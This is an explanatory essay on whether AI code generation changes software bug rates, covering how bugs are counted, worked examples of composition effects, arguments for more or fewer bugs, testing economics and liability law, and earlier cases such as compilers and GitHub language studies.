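# Will AI code generation change the rate of software bugs as more people can program?

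## How the rate of software bugs is counted

A software bug is a fault in a program that makes it do something its users or makers did not intend. Since about 2021, code-generation models, which are AI models that write code from a description or from surrounding code, have taken on a good part of the work of writing programs. They let professionals produce more code, and they let people who cannot program build software that works. To measure whether the rate of bugs rises or falls as a result, a study must choose how to count bugs and what to divide the count by. Two studies that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same code.

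### The life of a bug

Engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures. In a set of definitions from the University of Pittsburgh, an error is something a developer does that puts a fault into a program, and a failure is a departure of the running system from its requirement. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but a programmer types "greater than 50". The slip is the error, the wrong comparison is the fault, and a failure occurs only when an order totals exactly 50 euros. Here, "bug" means a fault. A bug can go unnoticed for years, so every count of bugs includes only those that somebody has found. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit.

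*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) attributes bugs in conventional programming to human mistakes in the requirements, the design, the code itself or the joining of parts. With AI assistance, bugs can also come from a vague request, a model that writes wrong code or lacks the context, or a person who approves output that does not match what they wanted.

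Developers have three main ways to catch bugs before release. They run tests, which execute the program and compare what it does with what it should do. Colleagues review each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the codebase. Static analysis tools inspect code for likely faults without running it. In the projects studied in *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), static analysis found only some of the defect types that a review can find, while tests found completely different ones. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) classifies 187 bugs that reviewers missed in 173 pull requests.

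An escaped bug is one that neither testing nor review catches before release. ISTQB, the international board that certifies software testers, measures how well a stage of testing works by dividing the number of bugs it finds by that number plus all the bugs found afterwards by any means. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) covers a program of 22,444 lines in which testers found 110 bugs and users reported 2 after release, so testing caught about 98% of the known bugs. Defect density, the number of bugs per 1,000 lines of code, was 4.90 in testing and 0.089 after release, a 55-fold difference. A defect density is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the stage at which the bugs were counted. Published figures often omit the stage, including the average of 5.9 for Java projects that the paper uses for comparison.

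After release, a user notices a failure and files a bug report, or ticket. A developer then finds the fault and ships a fix, or undoes the change that caused it, which programmers call a revert. These steps take time, and for vulnerabilities the delay can be long. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) cites a large study in which attacks on unknown flaws went undisclosed for 312 days on average. Recent software therefore looks less buggy than it is, which makes it hard to judge the effect of AI tools that change every few months.

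### The tools, and who uses them

The earliest tools are autocomplete assistants, which suggest the next lines while a programmer types. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, describe the progression from editors that completed single words to TabNine, around 2018, and then GitHub Copilot, which suggested whole functions. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, let people ask for code in plain language and copy the answer into a project. Coding agents such as Devin and Claude Code came next. These AI systems plan, write, run and edit code over many steps. They can run the tests, read the error messages, try again and submit a pull request.

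People check less of the work at each step of this sequence. Jha and colleagues divide the change into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 0 the programmer accepts or refuses every suggestion. At level 2 she approves each set of edits across several files, and by level 4 she sees only the finished result, such as a pull request or a live application. The level depends on how a team works, so one team can use an agent at level 2 while another uses the same agent at level 4. A study that reports only that its programmers "used AI" leaves out how much they checked, which is the factor most likely to affect the bugs.

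The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for accepting AI-written code with little inspection or understanding of it. People now use it for almost any programming done by conversing with an AI. The narrow sense is more useful for counting bugs because it covers only software that people build by describing it to an AI, with little or no human review of the code.

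Vibe coders include both professionals and newcomers, who could not have built the software without a code-generation model. Many newcomers use app builders such as Bolt and Replit, which turn a conversation into a running application. Professionals can read the code when it matters, and they usually have colleagues who review it and a system that collects complaints. Newcomers often lack all three. This probably affects how many bugs reach users, and it certainly affects how many are recorded, because professional teams keep most of the data that researchers mine. Newcomers can also change the average bug rate for all software without anyone's work getting worse, which statisticians call a composition effect.

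### Bugs per what?

The most common rate is defect density, the number of bugs per unit of code, usually a thousand lines. It doesn't account for how much code a task took. Bugs per change, usually per pull request, helps a team decide how much review it needs. Bugs per feature is closer to what customers care about, which is how much trouble a new function brings. Bugs per application suits newcomers, who tend to write whole small programs rather than add to large ones. The total number of bugs matters to the people who have to fix them or live with them. Any of these counts can be weighted by severity and number of users, since a payroll error that affects 100,000 people matters more than a crooked button in an app with one user.

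These rates can move in opposite directions. For example, a feature might take 1,000 lines when a programmer writes it by hand, with 5 escaped bugs per 1,000 lines. With an assistant, the same feature might take 1,500 lines, with 4 escaped bugs per 1,000. The team might also ship 130 features in the time it used to need for 100.

| | By hand | With assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per feature | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
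| Escaped bugs per 1,000 lines | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| Escaped bugs per feature | 5 | 6 | +20% |
| Features shipped | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Total escaped bugs | 500 | 780 | +56% |

The total number of bugs is the number of features × lines per feature × bugs per line. If the number of features rises by 30%, lines per feature rise by 50%, and bugs per line fall by 20%, the total rises by 56% (1.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.56). Bugs per feature rise by 20%, even though each line has fewer bugs on average. With 50% more lines per feature, bugs per line would have to fall by a third to keep bugs per feature constant. With 30% more features as well, they would have to fall by almost half to keep the total constant.

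Other rates could be higher or lower with the assistant. If the hand-written feature arrived as one pull request and the assisted one as two, bugs per pull request would drop from 5 to 3 only because the work was split. If one of the five hand-written bugs lost customers' orders, while all six of the assistant's only misplaced some text, a count weighted by severity would be lower for the assistant.

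Whether the extra 500 lines are realistic depends partly on whether tests are counted. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compared successful agent patches with the developers' own on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 1.09 times as many outside test files, because much of the surplus was new tests. On a second benchmark, whose tasks are longer and mostly add features, non-test code made up the larger part of the surplus. A programmer's essay on recent models, *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, puts the usual excess at two to three times what the job needs. The size of AI changes also varies by tool. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from Claude and Devin were larger than human ones and Copilot's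 were smaller, though people may give these tools different jobs.

The ratio decides the answer. At 1,090 lines instead of 1,500, the assisted feature above would carry 4.4 bugs, fewer than the hand-written one.

Real data show the same reversal. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, gave five models the same 4,442 Java assignments and ran the results through SonarQube, a static-analysis product that their employer sells. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest density of warnings classed as bugs, 1.14 per 1,000 lines, and the small model OpenCoder-8B had the highest, 2.05. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 had 423 such warnings in all and OpenCoder-8B had 247, since the first had written three times as much code. (OpenCoder-8B also failed more of the functional tests, so its shorter answers were no bargain.)

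Some researchers don't use lines of code at all. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Garousi, 2026), a study of one software company, counts bugs per task completed and per hour worked. Garousi rejects bugs per line because much of the company's work was changing or deleting old code, where a few lines may take days and a large mechanical edit almost no time.

A bug rate per line of code depends on which lines are counted. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) covers, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into what users committed (saved to the project's history). Dividing bugs by all generated lines would therefore make the agents' bug rate look lower than dividing by committed lines. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written code with human code of about the same length from the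 same project. Matching by length makes the bug densities comparable, but it hides any tendency of AI to use more lines for the same job.

### Stand-ins for a bug count

Nobody has a full list of the bugs in a program, so researchers count the traces that bugs leave.

Bug tickets are the most obvious record of bugs, but they are unreliable. For *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), researchers read 11,295 tickets that developers had labelled as bugs and linked to code changes. In the median project, 42.3% of them were not bugs. Tickets also miss bugs, and a program whose users have nowhere to report problems has no tickets. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) notes that many genuine fixes are never linked to a ticket.

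Reverts are cleaner evidence, because a developer chose to undo a change. They miss most bugs, which programmers fix by writing more code. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reverts made up roughly 13% of the changes related to fixes in 22 large C and C++ projects. Developers also revert working code, for instance when a better version replaces it. The usual alternative is to start from a fix and trace the bug to the last change made to the lines the fix touches. *ReDef* cites a check in which only about half the changes identified this way had introduced the bug, which is a serious weakness for telling AI-made bugs from human ones.

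Static-analysis warnings are easy to count on any amount of code, but scanners have no information about what a program was meant to do, so they miss most errors of intent, such as the free-delivery slip above. The number of warnings is a poor guide even to security flaws, which scanner developers have worked on for decades. Tang and colleagues ran seven versions or configurations of three scanners on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half of them vulnerable and half fixed, and measured how often a vulnerable snapshot drew more warnings than a fixed one. The scanners scored between 0.495 and 0.526, where random guessing would score 0.5. This is a hard test, since the two versions of a file may differ by only a line or two, and warnings may still separate very bad code from good. Many warnings also point to nothing an attacker could use. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026)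 surveys 246 security scanners and finds that only 11.8% come with a claim to have found even one exploitable flaw.

According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), classic studies found that about 75% of code review comments concern maintainability, such as naming and structure, rather than faults in what the program does. Counting bugs from review comments also misses any that reviewers overlooked and any in code that nobody reviewed. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that developers had replied to, and found that the developers had rejected 56.3% of them, often as invalid.

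Counts of published vulnerabilities leave out bugs that attackers can't exploit. They also rise when more people look for vulnerabilities, even if the code has not got worse. Outage records capture only failures big enough to stop a service, so they miss programs that keep running but give wrong results. They also mix outages caused by bugs with those caused by broken hardware and surges in traffic.

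### Separating the tool from everything else

Even a perfect count of bugs would not show why the rate changed. Programmers who adopt a new tool early may be better than their colleagues, or may be working on easier projects. A randomised trial addresses this by randomly assigning people or tasks to work with or without the tool, so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in the tool. The usual weakness of these trials is a lack of realism. If a trial ends when participants hand in their code, researchers can count the bugs in it but can't tell which ones a real team's checks would have missed.

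When researchers cannot randomly assign who uses a tool, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that adopts the tool with the change in a group that does not. If adopters go from 10 bugs per 100 changes to 14 while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the tool is 2 extra bugs per 100 changes. This estimate is valid only if both groups' bug rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

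A before-and-after comparison has no second group to compare against. After Garousi's company started sending developers private notes about their own recurring mistakes, average bugs per task fell from 0.42 to 0.34. But over the same period the developers gained experience, the systems matured and the company tightened its checks, so he treats the link between the notes and the fall as only a tentative association.

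Before-and-after comparisons and controlled trials both work poorly for newcomers who could not have built the software without AI. They have no earlier bug rate to compare with, and a control group of such people working without AI would produce no software to check for bugs.

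## Why easier programming could mean more bugs, or fewer

Researchers raised both sides of this question before most programmers had tried a code-generation model. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants power GitHub Copilot, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems on the first attempt, so its users had many wrong answers to catch. Chen and colleagues warned that users might rely on the model too much, because it could suggest code that looks right but doesn't do what the user intended, and that this "could particularly affect novice programmers". They added that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine without checking it, might become harder to prevent as models improved. But they also hoped non-programmers would write specifications and let Codex draft the program, and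 they thought later models might write more secure code than the average developer, though they called this far from certain.

A year later, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind were more hopeful. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, they wrote that such systems could make programming "more productive and accessible" and, in the extreme case, let people create software without knowing how to code. They pointed out that earlier automation, such as compilers, had opened the field to more people. They also expected models to repeat bugs and outdated habits from their training code, as human programmers do when they copy old code.

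### The argument for more bugs

Suppose a shop owner who can't program asks an AI for an online shop. She describes what she wants but leaves out the edge cases, and the AI writes code that runs. She can't read the code or judge its tests, and no colleague reviews it, but she trusts it because it looks finished. When it fails, her customers may suffer most of the harm.

Bugs can start with the request itself. If a shop owner asks for free delivery "over 50 euros", she has not said what happens at exactly 50, or whether a discount counts before or after the threshold. *AI for software engineering* (2025) points out that clients have always given programmers incomplete and slightly wrong requirements and relied on their common sense to fix them. Code generated directly from such requirements will repeat their mistakes. Today's models do fill many gaps sensibly, and an agent can ask questions,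 which the *SWE-Clar* benchmark (2026) tests by checking whether coding agents ask clients for missing requirements. Still, only the owner knows which rule she wants, so a model that picks a reasonable rule without asking can pick the wrong one.

She also has to check the program. Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* that vibe coding leaves the human two tasks, stating requirements and judging output. The shop owner might place test orders of 30 and 80 euros and see both work. The agent might also report that 40 automated tests pass, but she can't tell whether any covers an order of exactly 50 euros.

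Two small surveys suggest how hard it is for non-programmers to judge AI-generated code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people who worked in marketing or sales and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each read an AI's plain-language account of how it had solved eight data-analysis tasks, such as predicting a company's sales. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three participants who were best at finding flaws earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Participants spotted no flaw consistently, and everybody missed some flaws that could lead to a bad business decision. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. When the AI was supposed to add useful new variables to the data, nobody named any that it had left out.

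In the second survey, 18 people read answers that the researchers had divided into clear steps. One answer claimed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. Eight of nine readers caught the error, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the answer also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did.

These numbers are tiny, and the surveys had no comparison group of programmers, so they cannot show that newcomers judge worse than professionals. The participants also could not run anything, while someone using a faulty app may see it fail. On the other hand, the warnings and the bonus gave them more reason to look for mistakes than a newcomer normally has. The participants' difficulty with missing steps matters most here, because an unhandled edge case is a missing step.

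Users' trust can then cancel out improvements in the model. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 requests wrong, and a wary user checks every answer and catches 80% of the mistakes. Four wrong answers get through. If a better model gets only five wrong but the user stops checking, all five get through. Experiments have since measured this kind of overconfidence among programmers. Mistakes can also compound. Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and a newcomer will not notice the bugs she passes back to the model.

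Newcomers might improve, as beginners always have. Denny, Prather and colleagues (2023) worry in *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* that the tools get in the way of this learning. Students who get used to automatic suggestions may stop reading the problem carefully, or at all, and so never practise working out the steps of a solution. Newcomers who only want a working app have even less reason to practise.

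Bugs could also increase in professionals' code, because their review time does not grow with their output. If a team ships 50% more code and its reviewers work the same hours, each line gets a third less attention. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that writing code has sped up much more than the human stages of software delivery that follow it. It uses the term "verification tax" for the burden of checking, including reviewers' time, rework and escaped failures. *Software Reuse in the Generative AI Era* (2025) adds that even experienced developers may be unable to judge the quality of generated code once a tool produces whole systems at a time. Evidence of this bottleneck would be in companies' own records.

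### The argument for fewer bugs

Most programming is routine work such as reading files, checking forms, converting dates and moving records, and programmers make mistakes in it because they are tired, bored or new to the language. A model doesn't get tired, and its training data includes thousands of versions of the same tasks. If it makes fewer mistakes than a programmer would, writes tests the programmer would have skipped and leaves the programmer time to check the code, the code should have fewer bugs per line.

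Even the first models were better than many beginners. Denny and colleagues gave Codex the questions from two exams in an introductory Python course and marked it by the same rules as the students. It scored about 78% on each exam and ranked 17th among 71 students. They also ran it 50 times on each of seven wordings of a classic exercise, averaging the valid values in a list. Its answers scored about 50% on average and did badly when the list had no valid values, a case that someone asking for such a program is also unlikely to think of. Codex's results support the optimists on ordinary cases and the pessimists on edge cases, but current models are far stronger, so the gap between the two needs measuring again.

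Tests are a stronger reason for optimism. Programmers tend to write too few because the work is tedious and the benefit comes later. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) describes tests and reviews in conventional projects as mostly manual or incomplete. In AI-driven projects, AI can generate tests and help with reviews, but people have to put more effort into evaluating the results. This comparison is a qualitative judgement, not a measurement.

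*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study at the carmaker BMW in which a tool turned requests for a mobile app into Gherkin, a format for writing tests as structured, plain-language scenarios. Generation took under five minutes, and practitioners reported that it often saved a full developer-day per feature. Such scenarios could help newcomers more than professionals. Without being able to read code, the shop owner can read "given an order of exactly 50 euros, delivery is free" and say whether that is what she wants.

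She has to read the test, though, because if the model misreads the delivery rule and bases both the code and the test on that misreading, the test will pass. Generated tests are much better at catching code that departs from the specification than at catching a wrong specification. They may also be the wrong kind of test. Google's *Testing for Reliability* places unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, among the tests that take the least time and computing power. Bugs in how the pieces fit together need larger tests that take more of both.

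Counting bugs in software also leaves out the mistakes that software prevents. Suppose the treasurer of a sports club copies 400 membership payments a month into a ledger by hand and gets 1 in 100 wrong. She asks an AI for a small program to do it, and the program has a bug that misfiles one payment a month. The program adds a software bug but cuts the club's errors from four a month to one. Errors fall only if the program replaces something people already did badly. A program for a task that nobody did before can only add errors, though it may still be worth having.

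Professional programmers could use the time they save on typing to check their code. But they may not save much time, because, as Chen and colleagues note, engineers spend much of their day on other work, such as talking to colleagues and writing design documents. Their employers may also prefer that they use it to build more features.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) says that software written on demand by AI is generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models write insecure code and the people vibe coding don't understand security. He also thinks much of it will be hard to attack, because a program made for one person or office has few users, outsiders rarely see its code, and its owner may delete it within days. He expects AI tools that find and patch flaws to become part of normal development, which would favour defenders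 of new software. Schneier presents the essay as optimistic speculation and lists several unknowns, including how much better models will get at writing secure code.

### Adding up the groups

Both arguments can be right about the people they describe and still leave the overall result open, because the result also depends on who writes how much. The total is

escaped bugs = sum over groups of (code shipped × bugs introduced per unit × share of those bugs not caught)

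Suppose only professionals and newcomers write code, measured in units of 1,000 lines. When the tools are first spreading, professionals write 95 of every 100 units and newcomers write 5. Later, when the tools are better and more people use them, professionals write 130 units and newcomers write 70.

| | Professionals | Newcomers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: units shipped | 95 | 5 | 100 |
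| Before: escaped bugs per unit | 5 | 20 | 5.75 |
| Before: escaped bugs | 475 | 100 | 575 |
| After: units shipped | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| After: escaped bugs per unit | 4 | 15 | 7.85 |
| After: escaped bugs | 520 | 1,050 | 1,570 |

Professionals' bug rate falls by a fifth and newcomers' by a quarter, yet the average rate rises from 5.75 to 7.85 and total bugs nearly triple. The average rises because newcomers' share of the code grows from 5% to 35%, a composition effect that adds 3.3. If the shares had not changed, the two groups' improvements would have lowered the average by 1.2.

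With these rates, the average bug rate falls only if newcomers write less than about 16% of the code. (The average is 4 + 11 × the newcomers' share, so it reaches 5.75 when the share is 0.159.) If professionals write 130 units, newcomers can write about 25 before the average stops falling. The total number of bugs stays below 575 only if newcomers write fewer than 4 units, which is less than they wrote at the start.

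Newcomers could keep releasing more bugs than professionals even with identical tools, because they may miss more bugs when checking the code. Suppose the same model writes code for both groups and introduces 20 bugs per unit. Professionals, with their reviewers and test systems, miss 20% of them, so 4 escape. Newcomers miss 75%, so 15 escape.

Composition effects appear in real data about AI code. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) compares pull requests that an agent made alone with those that a person co-authored. With all agents pooled, the co-authored ones appear to do 26 percentage points worse, but that gap comes from the mix of agents. Within each agent, the co-authored ones do clearly better for Copilot and Devin, and the gap for the other three is too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing pull requests within the same project and with similar structure removes most of the remaining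 differences, leaving no clear effect for any agent. Newcomers and professionals also build different things, so comparing their bug rates without accounting for the type of software could mislead in the same way.

Bugs could also go unnoticed for longer. Insurers set money aside for accidents that have happened but haven't been reported, and the blogger fffej argues in *ai is going to break our software* that software has a similar hidden liability. If AI makes code grow faster than people's use of it, each piece of code gets less use, and its bugs take longer to surface. This is partly reassuring, since a bug that nobody ever runs into does no harm.

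### How many bugs a maker chooses to leave

The rates in the formula depend partly on how much testing people choose to do, and nobody tests until no bugs remain. A maker who considers only her own costs stops testing when another hour would cost her more than the bugs it would prevent.

Suppose a program has 16 bugs and each hour of testing finds half of those that remain. An hour costs the maker 60 euros, and each escaped bug costs her 100 euros in refunds and lost customers. The first hour finds 8 bugs and saves her 800 euros, and the next three save 400, 200 and 100. A fifth hour would find half a bug on average and save 50 euros, so she stops after four hours with one bug left. If her costs change, so does the point at which she stops.

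| | Cost of an hour's testing | Cost to the maker of an escaped bug | Hours of testing | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €60 | €100 | 4 | 1 |
| AI makes testing cheaper | €15 | €100 | 6 | 0.25 |
| AI makes the hour worth more spent on new features | €250 | €100 | 2 | 4 |
| Others bear most of the harm | €60 | €10 | 1 | 8 |
| The maker also pays for €400 of harm to users | €60 | €500 | 7 | 0.125 |

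Cheaper testing encourages developers to test more, but cheaper coding encourages them to test less. If an AI can do an hour's testing for a quarter of the price, a developer buys more of it. If an hour of her own time can produce a feature worth 250 euros, she gives up that feature when she spends the hour testing. AI lowers the price of both coding and testing, so the net effect depends on whether testing still needs human hours. If people must read every test and judge every result, cheap coding makes testing relatively more expensive.

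Fixing bugs also gets cheaper, which weakens the case for testing before release. *Sell First, Fix Later* presents an economic model in which writing a patch costs about the same however many customers install it, so a vendor with a large market has reason to release a buggier product early and fix it afterwards. In the model, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, so more bugs at release don't always mean that something has gone wrong. By the same reasoning, a newcomer with 30 users may release early and never fix the bugs, because she can't spread the cost of a patch over a large market.

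Buyers could refuse to pay for bad software if they could recognise it. In their 2006 review *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore explain why buyers often can't, using George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay more than about $1,500, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers likewise can't see how secure a product is, so they won't pay extra for security. Vendors gain more by adding features and being first to market, which makes "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" a rational policy. AI app builders probably make the problem worse, because a polished interface used to suggest that somebody had spent months on a product but may now reflect only an afternoon's work.

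Harm to third parties has the largest effect on how much testing is enough. Anderson and Moore compare insecure software to air pollution, since people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear the full consequences. How much this applies to newcomers depends on what they build. Shape of Code's *The future is a personal menagerie of bespoke apps* expects most of their programs to solve their own problems, because selling a personal project is rarely worth the effort. Someone who builds a recipe planner for herself bears all the harm when it fails, so if she tests it for only five minutes, that is probably the right amount. The shop owner's bugs also harm the customers whose addresses she stores. The same blog post estimates that four times as many people want to build software as there are developers. The author bases this on the people who used to drop out of hackathons because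 they couldn't code, and admits that this is a niche sample.

Liability is the usual way to make the maker bear the harm. Anderson and Moore compare American and British banks. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed card transactions unless the bank could prove cheating, while British banks could mostly insist that their cash machines were secure. British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

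The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will extend liability for software by counting it as a product, starting with products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer can be any person or company, including one that has a product made and sells it under its own name, so a newcomer who sells a vibe-coded app could count as one. Contracts cannot exclude the liability. But the directive applies only to death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover a wrong invoice total or free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. It also does little for people harmed by a maker with no money to pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

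EU security law also gives manufacturers, including makers of apps, a reason to prevent bugs that attackers can exploit. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that since 11 September they have had 24 hours to give an early warning of a vulnerability in their product that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to file a full notification. However, these reports will also push up the count of known vulnerabilities.

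*System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the least effort anyone makes, or on the single best effort. Anderson and Moore apply this to software, where a program's correctness can depend on the most careless programmer, while testing depends on everyone's combined work. Adding people therefore makes testing better and programming worse, so they conclude that companies should hire more testers and fewer, more competent programmers. By this reasoning, newcomers do the least damage when they build separate programs and the most when they add code to a system that others depend on. A tool that raises the standard of the most careless contributor would help most in such shared systems.

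Newcomers can also weaken shared code without editing it. Most applications rely on open-source components that volunteers maintain. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models what happens if maintainers earn rewards, such as attention or donations, only from people who use their project directly. If half of the users reach the project through an AI instead, the reward per user halves. Easier production encourages new projects in the model, but the loss of reward outweighs this, and the number, variety and quality of projects all fall. The result depends on the assumption about rewards, so maintainers whose employers pay them, or who find other income, would not respond this way.

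### What each argument has to assume

Newcomers will raise the average only if their code has many more escaped bugs than professional code and makes up a large share of what people ship. In the example above, newcomers write 35% of the code, and the average rises because 15 bugs per unit escape them. If only 9 escaped, the average would not change. Pessimists therefore need evidence on both the quality and the quantity of newcomers' software. Evidence on quantity is harder to find because few newcomers publish their code or keep records.

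The argument about professionals applies even if no new people start programming. It assumes that reviewers catch a smaller share of bugs when they have more code to read, and that the models' better code does not make up for this. If a team ships 50% more code and the share of bugs it misses rises from 20% to 25%, the number of bugs introduced per unit of code must fall by almost half to keep the total number of missed bugs constant.

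Optimists must assume that models reduce mistakes across the whole job, including misunderstood requests, and not only in writing the code. They must also assume that the tests are independent enough of the code to catch its errors, and that people spend some of the time they save on checking. If the amount of code doubles, the total number of bugs will fall only if the average per unit of code drops by more than half. In the example, the average would have to drop below 2.9, and even the professionals' code has 4.

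Much of the disagreement is about whether tools can do the checking that newcomers can't. In the case where the same model introduces 20 bugs per unit for everyone, newcomers miss 75% of them. If automatic tests and AI reviewers cut that share to 45%, the average would return to 5.75, and any further improvement would lower it. Tools that only catch bugs a professional's checks would have caught anyway would help newcomers a great deal but do little for professionals.

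## Earlier cases: compilers, spreadsheets and app builders

Programming has become easier several times before. Compilers let professionals do the same job in fewer lines. Spreadsheets let office workers program without thinking of it as programming, and web services that generate phone apps let people publish software without writing any code. These tools differ from code-generation models in important ways, but for some of them researchers have measured how many more mistakes beginners make than experienced people, and how many of those mistakes anyone catches.

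### Fewer lines for the same job

Early programmers wrote in assembly language, where a line usually stands for one processor instruction. A line of a high-level language such as C or Java can do the work of several instructions, and a compiler translates the program into a form the processor can run. If programmers make about the same number of mistakes per line in any language, programs in high-level languages have fewer bugs because they have fewer lines. For example, at 10 bugs per 1,000 lines, a task that takes 1,000 lines of assembly or 200 lines of C would have 10 bugs in assembly and 2 in C. The total number of bugs would then rise only if people wrote more than five times as many programs.

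The evidence for a constant rate of bugs per line is old and disputed. *Comments on “estimating the number of faults in code”* (Lipow, 1986) replied to a paper that had found the same number of bugs per line in assembly and high-level code. Lipow had published the opposite result. He wrote that the paper contained technical errors and used wrong data, and he also corrected some of his own figures. In *Number of Faults per Line of Code* (1982), he estimated that bugs per line increase with the length of a program. If so, a shorter program has fewer bugs both because it has fewer lines and because it has fewer bugs per line.

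Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, thinks error rates are similar because people are similar. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), he cites research in which people got 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial mental actions wrong, in tasks from writing to arithmetic. He also lists four collections of industrial code inspections, in which reviewers found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. These collections don't compare languages, so they are consistent with a constant rate but don't prove it.

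Prechelt's *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (2000) compared 80 programs that 74 programmers wrote for the same task, turning telephone numbers into words. People using scripting languages such as Python and Perl took about half as long as those using C, C++ or Java and wrote about half as many lines, so lines per hour were roughly the same. The study is less useful for comparing bugs, because Prechelt kept only the C, C++ and Java programs that had passed an acceptance test, while the script programmers had the answers he later used to score reliability. But about a third of the programmers in both groups at first misread the same sentence in the requirements and wrote an incorrect program, so using an easier language didn't prevent that mistake.

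One sentence of plain English may replace a hundred lines of C, but it is a less exact way to specify a program. Apart from rare compiler bugs, a C program determines what the machine will do, so a programmer who has checked the C can ignore the instructions underneath. A request to a model leaves most details open, and the same request can produce different programs on different days. Somebody still has to check the generated code, which may be longer than a person's version. Code-generation models may therefore reduce only the number of lines a person types, whereas high-level languages also reduced the number that could contain a bug.

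### The dispute over languages on GitHub

By the 2010s researchers could compare languages on a much larger scale, because the code-hosting site GitHub keeps the history of millions of projects. Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014), in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, collected 729 popular projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits. They treated a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "error", "bug", "fix" or "issue". They estimated how far each language's number of bug fixes differed from the average, after adjusting for the project's age, size, number of commits and number of developers.

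Ray and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average in bug fixes. They estimated that C++ had about 26% more bug fixes than expected, Clojure had 25% fewer, and TypeScript had 35% fewer, the largest difference. They called the effects modest because project size and team size mattered far more. They also warned that some languages might attract a certain type of person.

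For *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues spent more than six months trying to reproduce the results. The TypeScript effect came largely from a mix-up over file names. TypeScript files end in ".ts", but so do some files that hold translations of a program's text into other human languages. The earliest "TypeScript" commit dated from 2003, years before the language existed, and only 16 of the 41 supposed TypeScript projects contained any TypeScript. The data also listed V8, which is written mostly in C++, as a JavaScript project because most of its recorded commits were JavaScript tests.

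The labels for bug fixes were worse. Berger and colleagues had ten professional developers review 400 commits, with three judging each one. The developers decided that 36% of the commits labelled as bug fixes did not fix bugs, and that 11% of the other commits did. The keyword search had matched parts of words, so "Add lazyness to infix operators" counted as a bug fix because "infix" contains "fix". The share of false labels varied widely between projects, with 80% in one and 10% in another. In a third project, the search missed many real fixes because the developers wrote that they had "closed" an issue.

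After Berger and colleagues cleaned the data and allowed for wrong labels, only four of the 11 languages still differed significantly: C++, Clojure, Haskell and Ruby. The estimated effects shrank to 17% more bug fixes than average for C++ and 14% fewer for Clojure. Even these differences are of little use for prediction, because projects in the same language vary so much that the likely ranges for C++ and Clojure projects overlap heavily.

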